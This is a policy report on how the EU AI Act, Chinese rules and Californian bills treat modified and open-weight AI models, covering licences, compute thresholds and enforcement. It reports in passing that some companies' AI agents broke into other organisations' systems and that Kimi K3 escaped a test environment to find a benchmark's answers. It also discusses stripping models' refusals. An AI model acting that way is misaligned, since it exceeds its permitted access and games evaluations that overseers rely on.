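Distillation requires only a model's written answers, so a company can distil a closed model without its owner's permission, and the owner may find this hard to prove. Guo and colleagues report that some web pages in V3's training data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. They say they did not deliberately add such material in the final phase of pre-training. An outsider who noticed that two models were similar could not easily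 tell deliberate copying from this kind of accident. In either case, the EU's rules on modifiers do not help the original model's owner, because nobody has modified its model. The owner would have to rely on its terms of service or on intellectual property law.

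## The AI Act's exemption for open-source models

Providers that let anyone download their models, as DeepSeek did with its distilled models, can have lighter duties under the AI Act. The open-source exemption, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), frees providers of general-purpose models from three duties if they publish the model under a free and open-source licence and do not charge for it. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whatever their licence.

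| Duty | Ordinary model, exempt | Ordinary model, not exempt | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
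| Safety duties in Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

The AI Office loses some useful information under the exemption. Exempt providers do not have to give it technical documentation, which according to the European Commission covers a model's architecture, training process, data, computational resources and energy use. Exempt foreign providers also do not have to appoint a representative to act as the AI Office's contact. A representative that believes the provider is breaking the rules must give up the role and tell the AI Office why. Exempt providers still have to cooperate with the authorities, and the Commission can still demand information and impose fines.

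The missing documentation also affects modifiers, who need the base model's training compute to apply the one-third criterion. An exempt provider has no duty to keep that figure on file. If modifiers cannot estimate it, they have to use the much lower fallback threshold. The AI Office may not have the figure either.

### Separate rules for systems and components

Two other provisions of the Act mention open source and are easily confused with this exemption. One of them, Article 2(12), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*, exempts open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, banned under Article 5, or subject to the transparency rules in Article 50, which cover chatbots and systems that generate text or images. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, points out that this exempts only systems with minimal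 or no risk, which have no duties anyway. A laboratory that publishes a general-purpose model cannot rely on Article 2(12) for the model itself, and if it adds a chat window, the transparency rules apply to the resulting system.

Under Article 25(4), companies that supply parts for high-risk systems must normally give the system's provider written information about what they supply. Developers who publish tools and components under an open-source licence are exempt, although Recital 89 encourages them to document their work.

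This relief does not cover general-purpose models. If the Dutch firm built a tool for ranking emergency patients, the volunteers behind a free software library in that tool would have no obligations to the firm, but the American laboratory behind the open-weight model might still have to give it information. Article 53(2) frees the laboratory from its general duty to inform companies that build on the model, and it is unclear how the two provisions interact.

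Some open-source developers do not need the exemption, because the Act does not cover models developed solely for scientific research. It also defines placing a model on the market as part of a "commercial activity". Uploading weights to a public repository can count, but *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says the definition is unlikely to cover hobbyists. It describes the limits of commercial activity as an open question.

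### The conditions

A provider qualifies for the exemption only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and pass on the model. The European Commission's guidelines allow providers to verify users' identities for safety reasons, as long as they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A licence may require users to credit the original developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. According to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a licence that lets others turn the model into a closed product also qualifies.

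The guidelines give four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to research or non-commercial use
- bans on passing the model on
- restrictions on use that begin above a certain number of users
- a requirement to buy a separate commercial licence for particular uses

The provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The usage information must at least describe the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to build it into a system. It need not include the training method or test results. The usage information partly replaces what the provider would otherwise have to tell companies that build on the model.

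The rule against making money from the model is harder to apply. *Recital 103* of the AI Act excludes from the exemption any components that a developer sells "or otherwise" monetises, including through technical support or other related services. Read literally, that could exclude a laboratory that publishes its model's weights and also sells access to the model through its own servers, as many do. The European Commission's guidelines are more lenient. They exclude a model available only through the provider's paid or advertising-funded website, but allow purely optional paid services. They also allow a paid premium version, though that version would presumably need its own documentation if nobody could download it. A laboratory can reasonably rely on the guidelines for now, but a court could read the recital more strictly.

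The guidelines are stricter than the recital on personal data. The recital lets a developer use personal data to improve a model's security, compatibility or interoperability. The guidelines allow this only for security, and only if the developer gains nothing financially. A laboratory that asks for an email address before each download and later uses it for marketing would probably lose the exemption.

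### How real licences fare

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 61 percent had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT. These two software licences let people do almost anything with the work if they keep the copyright notice. Roughly 18 percent had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and another 15 percent stated no licence. Providers of general-purpose models with no stated licence cannot claim the exemption, even if they share the weights freely.

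Apache 2.0 and MIT are the easy cases. The Hugging Face guide expects both to qualify and names OLMo 2 as an exempt model.

Meta's Llama licence almost certainly does not qualify for the exemption. It requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence, which is nearly word for word one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying term. The test depends on what the licence says, so it doesn't matter that hardly any company is that large. The guide lists the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as not exempt.

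A base model's licence can also disqualify a modified version from the exemption. DeepSeek released its distilled models under the MIT licence, but Chae and colleagues note that the licences of the original base models also apply to them. The distilled models built on Llama are therefore subject to Meta's user threshold and would not qualify, while one built on a Qwen model with an Apache licence could.

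Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 is harder to classify. It is the MIT licence with one extra clause. Anyone who uses the model in a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in the product's interface. Chae and colleagues do not count such modified MIT licences as permissive.

Moonshot could argue that the clause only requires attribution, which the guidelines allow. Nobody has to pay or ask permission, and a licence that demanded the same credit from every licensee would presumably qualify, so it would be odd to penalise Moonshot for exempting small ones. The argument against Moonshot is that the duty begins at a certain number of users, and that a prominent label in a product is more than the usual credit and copyright notice. A company that did not want to advertise its supplier would see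 the clause as a restriction on use. The guidelines do not settle the point, but I think Moonshot has the better argument, because the Commission's example of a forbidden user threshold is one that triggers a need for further licensing.

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the new licence requires businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. That is a separate commercial licence for a particular use, so K3 would not qualify for the exemption even if it were an ordinary model. Willison credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

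Other restrictions are meant to prevent harm. Responsible AI Licences, such as the one for the language model BLOOM, forbid certain uses, as does DeepSeek's own licence for some of its models. These licences are not open source under the traditional definition, which does not allow a licence to discriminate against any field of activity. The European Commission, however, accepts specific safety terms if the forbidden use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, and if the terms are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory.

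A licence that bans using the model to develop biological weapons should still qualify for the exemption. A ban on all medical uses would be much harder to defend, since it would prevent the Dutch firm from drafting discharge letters as well as preventing dangerous advice. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) found that some licences ban using the model's outputs to train other models. This restriction protects the developer's business more than the public and would probably not be compatible with the exemption. Licences often list many forbidden uses, and it seems that the provider could lose the exemption over a single overbroad item.

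Some developers combine a standard licence with a separate acceptable-use policy. The Swiss model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) is released under Apache 2.0, but people must accept such a policy before they can download it. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 grants such broad rights that it leaves no room for use restrictions and often overrides them. If they are right, the policy has little legal force and Apertus qualifies for the exemption because of its licence. If the policy does bind people who accept it, the Commission would have to check whether its restrictions were proportionate. Keeping a record of who accepted the policy might also count as collecting personal data for a purpose other than security.

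Apertus should pass the test. Its developers have published their training and evaluation code, a training summary on the Commission's template, and a Code of Practice document that covers both transparency and copyright. The exemption would let them omit some of this documentation.

### Whether developers know the conditions

Few developers who publish models say how the Act applies to them. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than 4.2 million Hugging Face descriptions of models, data sets and applications, collected a few weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Only 1,394 contained a relevant mention of the Act. Most of those mentions claimed compliance or assigned responsibility for it, often to users, without explaining how anyone had complied.

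The researchers suspect that many publishers are silent because they believe, often wrongly, that they are exempt. They cite an earlier study in which only 37.8 percent of models on the site declared a machine-readable licence. The suspicion is reasonable, but the silence has other explanations. Most of the site's three million models are probably too small or specialised to be general-purpose, or are fine-tuned too lightly to make their publishers providers. Companies may also handle compliance elsewhere. At least one developer was confused, however. It claimed that its model was outside the Act because its training used less than 10^23 FLOP, a figure that appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

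### The case for and against

The legislators gave two reasons for the exemption. Open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and a provider that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information has already made its model highly transparent. But Recital 104 states that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. The legislators therefore kept the requirements for a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They also decided that openness did not justify exempting models with systemic risk.

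Open-source developers had lobbied for special treatment while legislators negotiated the Act. In EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, six organisations, including Hugging Face and GitHub, argued that open models are easier for outsiders to examine. They gave the example of Lensa, an app that turned people's photos into illustrations and produced sexualised pictures of women. A journalist was able to trace the problem to particular images in the training data of the underlying model, Stable Diffusion, because the non-profit LAION had published the data.

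They also argued that heavy duties would stop people from sharing models. Volunteers often have no legal staff to run a quality management system, no control over the computers they train on, and no organisation that could keep documents for ten years. EleutherAI itself was an informal group of researchers for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

Critics reply that many developers call a model open while hiding how they made it, a practice known as open-washing. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) assessed 40 language models and six image generators on 14 aspects of openness, such as training data, documentation and licensing. For many of them, at most the weights were open. Commenting on a February 2024 draft of the Act, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that the exemption would make the open-source label more valuable and encourage companies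 to do the minimum needed to earn it. They would judge openness by degree across many aspects, because a developer can easily put an open licence on the weights, which are the hardest part of a model for outsiders to interpret.

The European Open Source AI Index lists published weights and a technical paper for Kimi K2.5 but no training code, which the AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't require.

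The Lensa example actually supports the critics, because it was the training data that helped the journalist, and an exempt provider has to publish only a summary of that data. Published weights are valuable because they let outsiders test a model more fully than they could test a closed one. But weights don't show what the developer trained the model on, which tests it ran or what it found. Chae and colleagues looked for this information in the descriptions that accompany popular models. Three quarters of the descriptions contained some safety content, but often only a general warning that the model might produce harmful text, without a description of any test. The most downloaded models were no better documented than the rest, so popularity has not led developers to provide the missing information.

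The evidence that duties deter sharing is thin. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found one owner who had withdrawn two versions of Stable Diffusion partly to prepare for the Act, but the owner's notice also described a general clean-up of old models. The heaviest burdens the six organisations complained about were in the European Parliament's draft but are not in Article 53. In their paper, the organisations accepted that all general-purpose models put into service or made available on the market should meet basic requirements for technical documentation and risk assessment, but they did not want publication in a repository alone to trigger those requirements. The final Act is in one respect more generous than their proposal, since an open model can be in commercial use across the EU without its provider having to produce technical documentation or assess risks.

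Ending the exemption would give the critics only part of what they want, because researchers and the public would still have no right to see the documentation.

### What changes for a modifier

The exemption removes no safety duties for ordinary models, because Article 55 never applied to them. Providers of ordinary models do not have to test them for dangerous capabilities, whether they publish the models or keep them closed.

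Suppose the Dutch firm trains its American base model on so many medical texts that it meets the one-third criterion and becomes a provider. The base model is licensed under Apache 2.0, and both it and the modified model are ordinary models. If the firm does not release the modified weights, it has the usual documentation and copyright duties for its changes. If it publishes the modified model under Apache 2.0 with the required information, its only remaining duties are the copyright policy and the summary. It could still sell its discharge-letter assistant, because the guidelines allow optional paid services. A firm based outside the EU would also not have to appoint a representative.

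If the firm published the weights but allowed only non-commercial use, it would have the same duties as if it had kept them closed. It would also have those duties if it had modified Llama, because it could not remove Meta's conditions from the licence.

The firm doesn't have to check in any of these cases whether its training has weakened the model's refusals. Publishing the weights makes a failure to check more serious, because nobody can recall them, but it also lets outsiders find a problem they might never find in a closed model. The firm's duties don't depend on either effect.

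When a modifier keeps its version closed, the documentation can be incomplete. The modifier has to describe only its own training, and if the base model was exempt, its provider may never have written documentation for the modifier to add to. The AI Office could then receive complete documentation for the last quarter of a model's training and none for the first three quarters. The base model's public information would help, but it need not cover the training process or the tests. The Commission could fill this gap by asking the original provider for the missing information, if the provider still has it.

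A modifier that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model has every duty in the first table, whatever the model's licence. This applies even if it started from an exempt model and added enough training to pass 10^25 FLOP, as Cursor appears to have done. In that case, the modifier may be the first company in the chain with a duty to assess the model's risks.

The exemption can still affect safety indirectly. To designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission first has to learn that the model is unusually capable. Technical documentation would be an obvious source, since it records training and test results. For an exempt model, the AI Office can download the weights and run its own tests. This is more reliable than reading the provider's account, but it takes staff and computing time, and the Office would have to choose which models to test without documentation to guide it.

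## Chinese open-weight models under the EU's rules

The open-source exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so the duties of a developer that publishes its model's weights depend largely on whether the model counts as one. The best-known Chinese developers that publish weights are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Anyone in Europe can download many of their models.

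### How much compute the models used

The table applies the Commission's formula to the developers' published figures, counting only the parameters a model uses on each token. It covers only pre-training, so the true totals are somewhat higher.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 72 billion | up to 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | 78% |
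| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 104 billion | not known | above 10^25 if more than 16 trillion tokens | probably over 100% |

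The models from 2024 and 2025 are all below the threshold, including Kimi K2, whose figures come from the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025).

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP that its status depends on which training compute is counted. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model. Post-training equal to about 3 percent of the pre-training compute would take V4-Pro past the threshold, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 probably used more than that. But when a model is distilled, the European Commission does not count the compute used to train its parent model. DeepSeek could argue that its specialists were parents and leave out most of the reinforcement learning. The Commission could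 reply that a provider shouldn't be able to reduce its total by splitting one model's training into several. The permitted error is 30 percent, so an honest estimate could fall on either side of the threshold.

Kimi K3 is an easier case. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token, according to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of Moonshot's technical report. To stay below the threshold, Moonshot would have had to train it on fewer than about 16 trillion tokens. That is roughly what Moonshot used for K2, and half of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. If K3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, as K2.5 was in total, its training compute was about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

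In October 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which added much more training to K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot is the original provider, so the Commission would treat both versions as one model and add up their compute.

### How they compare with models that carry safety duties

On standard reasoning tests, V4-Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek concludes that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the leading models. OpenAI and Google almost certainly used more than 10^25 FLOP to train the two models that V4-Pro beat. If V4-Pro is an ordinary model, DeepSeek has no safety duties for it, while OpenAI and Google have them for models that scored lower.

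Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overall but not the strongest American models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A LessWrong commentary, *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, puts it about six months behind the best closed models and says its benchmark scores probably overstate its abilities. But it also cites a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's capabilities index that places K3 ahead of every model from Google, Meta and SpaceX.

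K3 was further behind in cybersecurity. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on recent flaws in a browser component. The best earlier open-weight model had scored 24 percent, and the closed leaders did much better. K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times, although the testers had switched off those models' safeguards.

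By October the gap in some skills had nearly closed. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot's models had improved even faster at hacking. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before the open release, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent. The precaution was worth taking, but it offset only a small part of the increase.

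DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test. If its size and training resemble those of V4-Flash, it was trained with roughly a quarter of the threshold compute, yet it is better at exploiting software than a model that is probably well above the threshold.

Developers trying to catch up have a strong reason to keep producing such models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company with a tenth of the chips has to get more out of each one, so a fixed compute threshold will tend to miss the developers that are best at catching up.

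### Two routes that do not depend on compute

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be a systemic-risk model. One way to qualify under Article 51 of the Act is to match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider must meet the safety duties as soon as the model reaches that level, without waiting for a decision.

This is difficult to apply because the Act leaves the Commission to specify the tests in later legislation (delegated acts). Until the Commission adopts one, its guidelines say a provider must notify it only if the provider passes 10^25 FLOP or modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the one-third criterion. A company that reached the top level with less compute would have all the duties in Article 55, but it would not have to notify the Commission and would have no official test to show that those duties applied.

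The second route is designation by the Commission, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the model's autonomy and tool use, its benchmark results and its reach in the EU. The provider's safety duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for new reasons.

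Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This test works for a model sold through an online account but works badly for open weights, because a company can download them without registering with the developer and then pass them on.

The Commission can use a separate form of designation when a provider should have notified it and did not. The provider's duties then apply from the moment the model qualified, and the Commission can also impose a fine. This form of designation would apply if K3 passed the compute threshold and Moonshot did not notify the Commission.

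The Commission does not appear to have designated any model by early December 2026, or to have announced that one below the threshold qualified through its capabilities alone. A decision on V4-Pro would depend partly on how many models count as "the most advanced". The Act uses the plural, and if the group is as large as the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues had in mind, a model can be several months behind the leader and still belong to it. That would weaken any argument DeepSeek based on its own estimate that it trails by three to six months. K3 ranked fourth on a widely used index of model performance when it came out.

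### The 2027 deadline

DeepSeek-V3, R1, the Qwen models in the table and Kimi K2 all came out before 2 August 2025, so their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. V4 and K3 came out later, so their providers do not get the extra time.

Models that developers have upgraded since then are harder to classify. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, but because it developed the model from V3, a literal reading of the lifecycle rule would treat V3.2 as already on the market before the duties began. Moonshot could make the same argument for K2.5, but it is weaker because K2.5's additional training was as large as K2's original run and looks like a second pre-training run. The lifecycle rule simplifies documentation, but it also gives providers a reason to keep extending old models until the deadline.

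### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained enforcement powers that include demanding documents and requiring providers to reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It first used them on 24 August, when it sent providers formal requests for information. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as EU representative for model providers.

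Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the news site Euractiv about the requests but did not name the recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission did not ask every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions.

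OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly received the security requests (Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026*, 2026). The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic came after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer. The AI Office had judged the documents that the two companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

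Nobody has said publicly whether the AI Office wrote to a Chinese company, but the criteria for the copyright requests suggest that it did. In early August, the research group AIAL looked for the public training summaries that even exempt providers must publish. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, and none for Moonshot's K3 or recent models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. If those companies have published nothing since, they have not met even the lightest of their duties for those models.

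In August, K3 escaped from a test environment and went online to find a benchmark's answers. If K3 is a systemic-risk model, Moonshot has to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. An escape that harmed nobody may not count as a serious incident, but in its security requests the Office was asking American companies to explain this kind of behaviour.

A company that ignores a request risks a binding one and then a fine, even if the AI Office never proves that its model breaks the rules. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. The last could help the Dutch firm if its supplier refuses to provide information that the Act requires.

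### Who has signed the Code of Practice

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign. The European Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese developers. The Commission nevertheless says that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed, a claim that was easier to accept before K3 was released.

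DeepSeek and Moonshot don't have to sign the Code of Practice, but the AI Office prefers to use technical dialogues, which require a willing provider. The LessWrong commentary on K3 predicts that Moonshot won't comply with EU law in practice and that the EU will do nothing about it for now.

### Reaching a provider in China

The practical effect of the Act's reach beyond the EU depends on what a company has to lose in Europe, which differs among the three developers.

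Alibaba has the most at stake. It sells cloud services from data centres in Germany and runs the shopping site AliExpress across the EU. Its annual turnover is more than $130 billion, so a fine of 3 percent of turnover could reach about $4 billion, and the Commission could collect it from assets in Europe. Moonshot had about 300 employees when it released K3, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. The Commission can fine a company with low turnover up to €15 million, but a Chinese court is unlikely to help collect the fine. If K3 is a systemic-risk model, Moonshot must appoint a representative in the EU, but if it ignores the rest of the Act, it can ignore this duty too.

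The Commission can also restrict a model or order its provider to withdraw it. That would be effective against Moonshot's app and paid online access, which depend on servers Moonshot controls, but it would do little about the weights. In January 2025, the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company had claimed that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download R1's weights and run the model on their own computer.

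Open weights let the AI Office evaluate K3 without Moonshot's cooperation and publish its findings, which would at least warn companies that use the model. The Office could also estimate K3's training compute. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* infers training compute from benchmark performance when a developer discloses nothing. This method assumes that models with similar scores took similar amounts of compute to train, so it will tend to overestimate the figure for a model that matches earlier ones using less compute.

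### What falls on European companies

If the Dutch firm builds its assistant on an unmodified copy of K3, it has its own duties as a system provider but does not take on Moonshot's. If Moonshot ignores the AI Office, no one in Europe automatically takes over the safety work Moonshot leaves undone.

The one exception arises when a developer's licence excludes the EU. If the Chinese developer Moonshot did this with a future model, a small company that sold a product built on that model in the EU would count as the model's provider. It could then be responsible for the adversarial testing and cybersecurity of a model with almost 3 trillion parameters. The company would more likely choose another model.

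The problems described earlier for hypothetical models also arise with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese base model just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A company that modified it would meet the one-third criterion after training all the model's weights on about 11 trillion more tokens. But about 1 trillion would take the total past the threshold, even without counting DeepSeek's own post-training. A company that trained it on a number of tokens between those two figures would push the model over the threshold but apparently have no provider's duties.

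Without a reliable figure for K3's original compute, a modifier has to use the fallback threshold. For a model of K3's design, that is about 5 trillion tokens if the model has systemic risk but only about 53 billion if it does not. The modifier therefore has to know whether K3 has systemic risk before it can work out its own status, and Moonshot and the Commission are the ones who can settle that. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, so an entry for K3 would resolve the problem.

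The firm also faces a risk to continuity. The Commission's orders go to the model's provider, and it is unclear what a company should do if the model its product is built on is withdrawn from the market. Keeping a tested alternative ready would reduce this risk.

### What China requires

Chinese law regulates these developers, but for a different purpose. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion, which in practice include most chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. No compute threshold applies. The measures exclude research and services that are not offered to the Chinese public, so publishing weights for Europeans to download does not in itself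 require a filing.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024 describes the assessment. The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse. The risks mostly concern content, such as political material, discrimination, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. The standard's introduction asks developers to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but the tests mainly measure other risks, so a model can pass them and still help a foreign user break into a network.

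China's rules are stricter than the EU's on small modifications. A Chinese company that only connects its application to a model already on file can usually complete a shorter registration. If it fine-tunes the model and offers the result to the public, it generally has to make a full filing of its own, however little compute it used. Under the standard, companies that build on someone else's model should also choose one that is on file.

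A Chinese firm that fine-tuned Qwen on medical notes and offered patients a chatbot would have to test the modified model before launch, and would probably notice if the training had weakened the refusals that the standard covers. The Dutch firm, doing the same with Qwen in Europe, would have no duty to test the modified model under the rules for general-purpose models.

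## How California and New York treat modified models

California's and New York's laws on advanced AI use a fixed training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Neither state has a test like the EU's one-third criterion. California's legislature earlier passed a bill with a separate rule for fine-tuning, but the governor vetoed it.

The American texts measure compute in "integer or floating-point operations", which this report treats as FLOP. They use "foundation model" for roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model.

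### SB 1047: a fixed line for fine-tuning

The vetoed bill was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, reproduces the text in its entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also applied to any model "created by fine-tuning a covered model" if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

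A company that did that much fine-tuning would have counted as a developer, with the same duties as one that had trained a covered model from scratch. It would have had to follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

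Legislators had first considered a relative test. thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes an earlier amendment that treated a fine-tuned model as separate from the original once the fine-tuning exceeded 25 percent of the original compute. A later California State Assembly committee analysis gives a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations without a cost condition, and the final text added the $10 million condition. The fixed figure is 30 percent of the compute for a base model at the 10^26 threshold, which is close to the earlier 25 percent, but only 3 percent for a base model trained with 10^27 operations.

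Pistillo and Villalobos note that the May 2024 version of the bill covered models expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. It could therefore have applied to a developer that reached that level with less compute. The legislators also dropped this clause, and the final version based coverage only on compute and cost.

### What SB 1047 left with the original developer

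SB 1047 treated a model fine-tuned below its threshold as a "covered model derivative" and gave the original developer some responsibility for it. The developer's safety protocol had to include tests of whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and explain how those tests accounted for later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. The developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause critical harm.

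This would have affected open-weight releases in particular. Because a model's refusals are easy to remove, a laboratory could hardly have relied on them alone to show that publishing the weights was safe. It would have needed a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss with the safeguards removed. The EU's guidelines do not assign responsibility for small modifications to anyone as clearly.

The bill limited the original developer's responsibility. The developer had to take "reasonable care" and be able to shut down the derivatives it controlled, but not others. Harm did not count if it came from information people could reasonably find elsewhere.

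The bill's definition of a derivative was ambiguous. It covered a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. A literal reading excludes any fine-tune that cost $10 million or less, which is almost all of them. The phrase could instead describe the upper limit, so that a derivative is any fine-tune too small to make its author a developer. That reading fits the rest of the bill much better, but a court might have had to decide.

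Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether the threshold for regulation should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks.

### SB 53: counting all the training

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

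The duties fall on a "frontier developer", which is defined more narrowly. The term covers someone who has trained or begun training a frontier model, for which "the person has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. The model's total can therefore include compute that the modifier did not use.

Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10^26 operations itself, so on the most natural reading neither is a frontier developer. The EU's guidelines have a similar gap at their threshold of 10^25 operations.

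A lawyer could argue for the opposite result, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the specifications for a frontier model, which include the rule for adding up compute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* correctly describes the model's compute as cumulative, but this doesn't settle whose compute makes someone a developer. The narrower reading seems stronger, because SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to keep the definition aimed at developers "who are themselves at the frontier", and a company that adds a modest amount of training to someone else's model may not be at the frontier.

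The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. The law's civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

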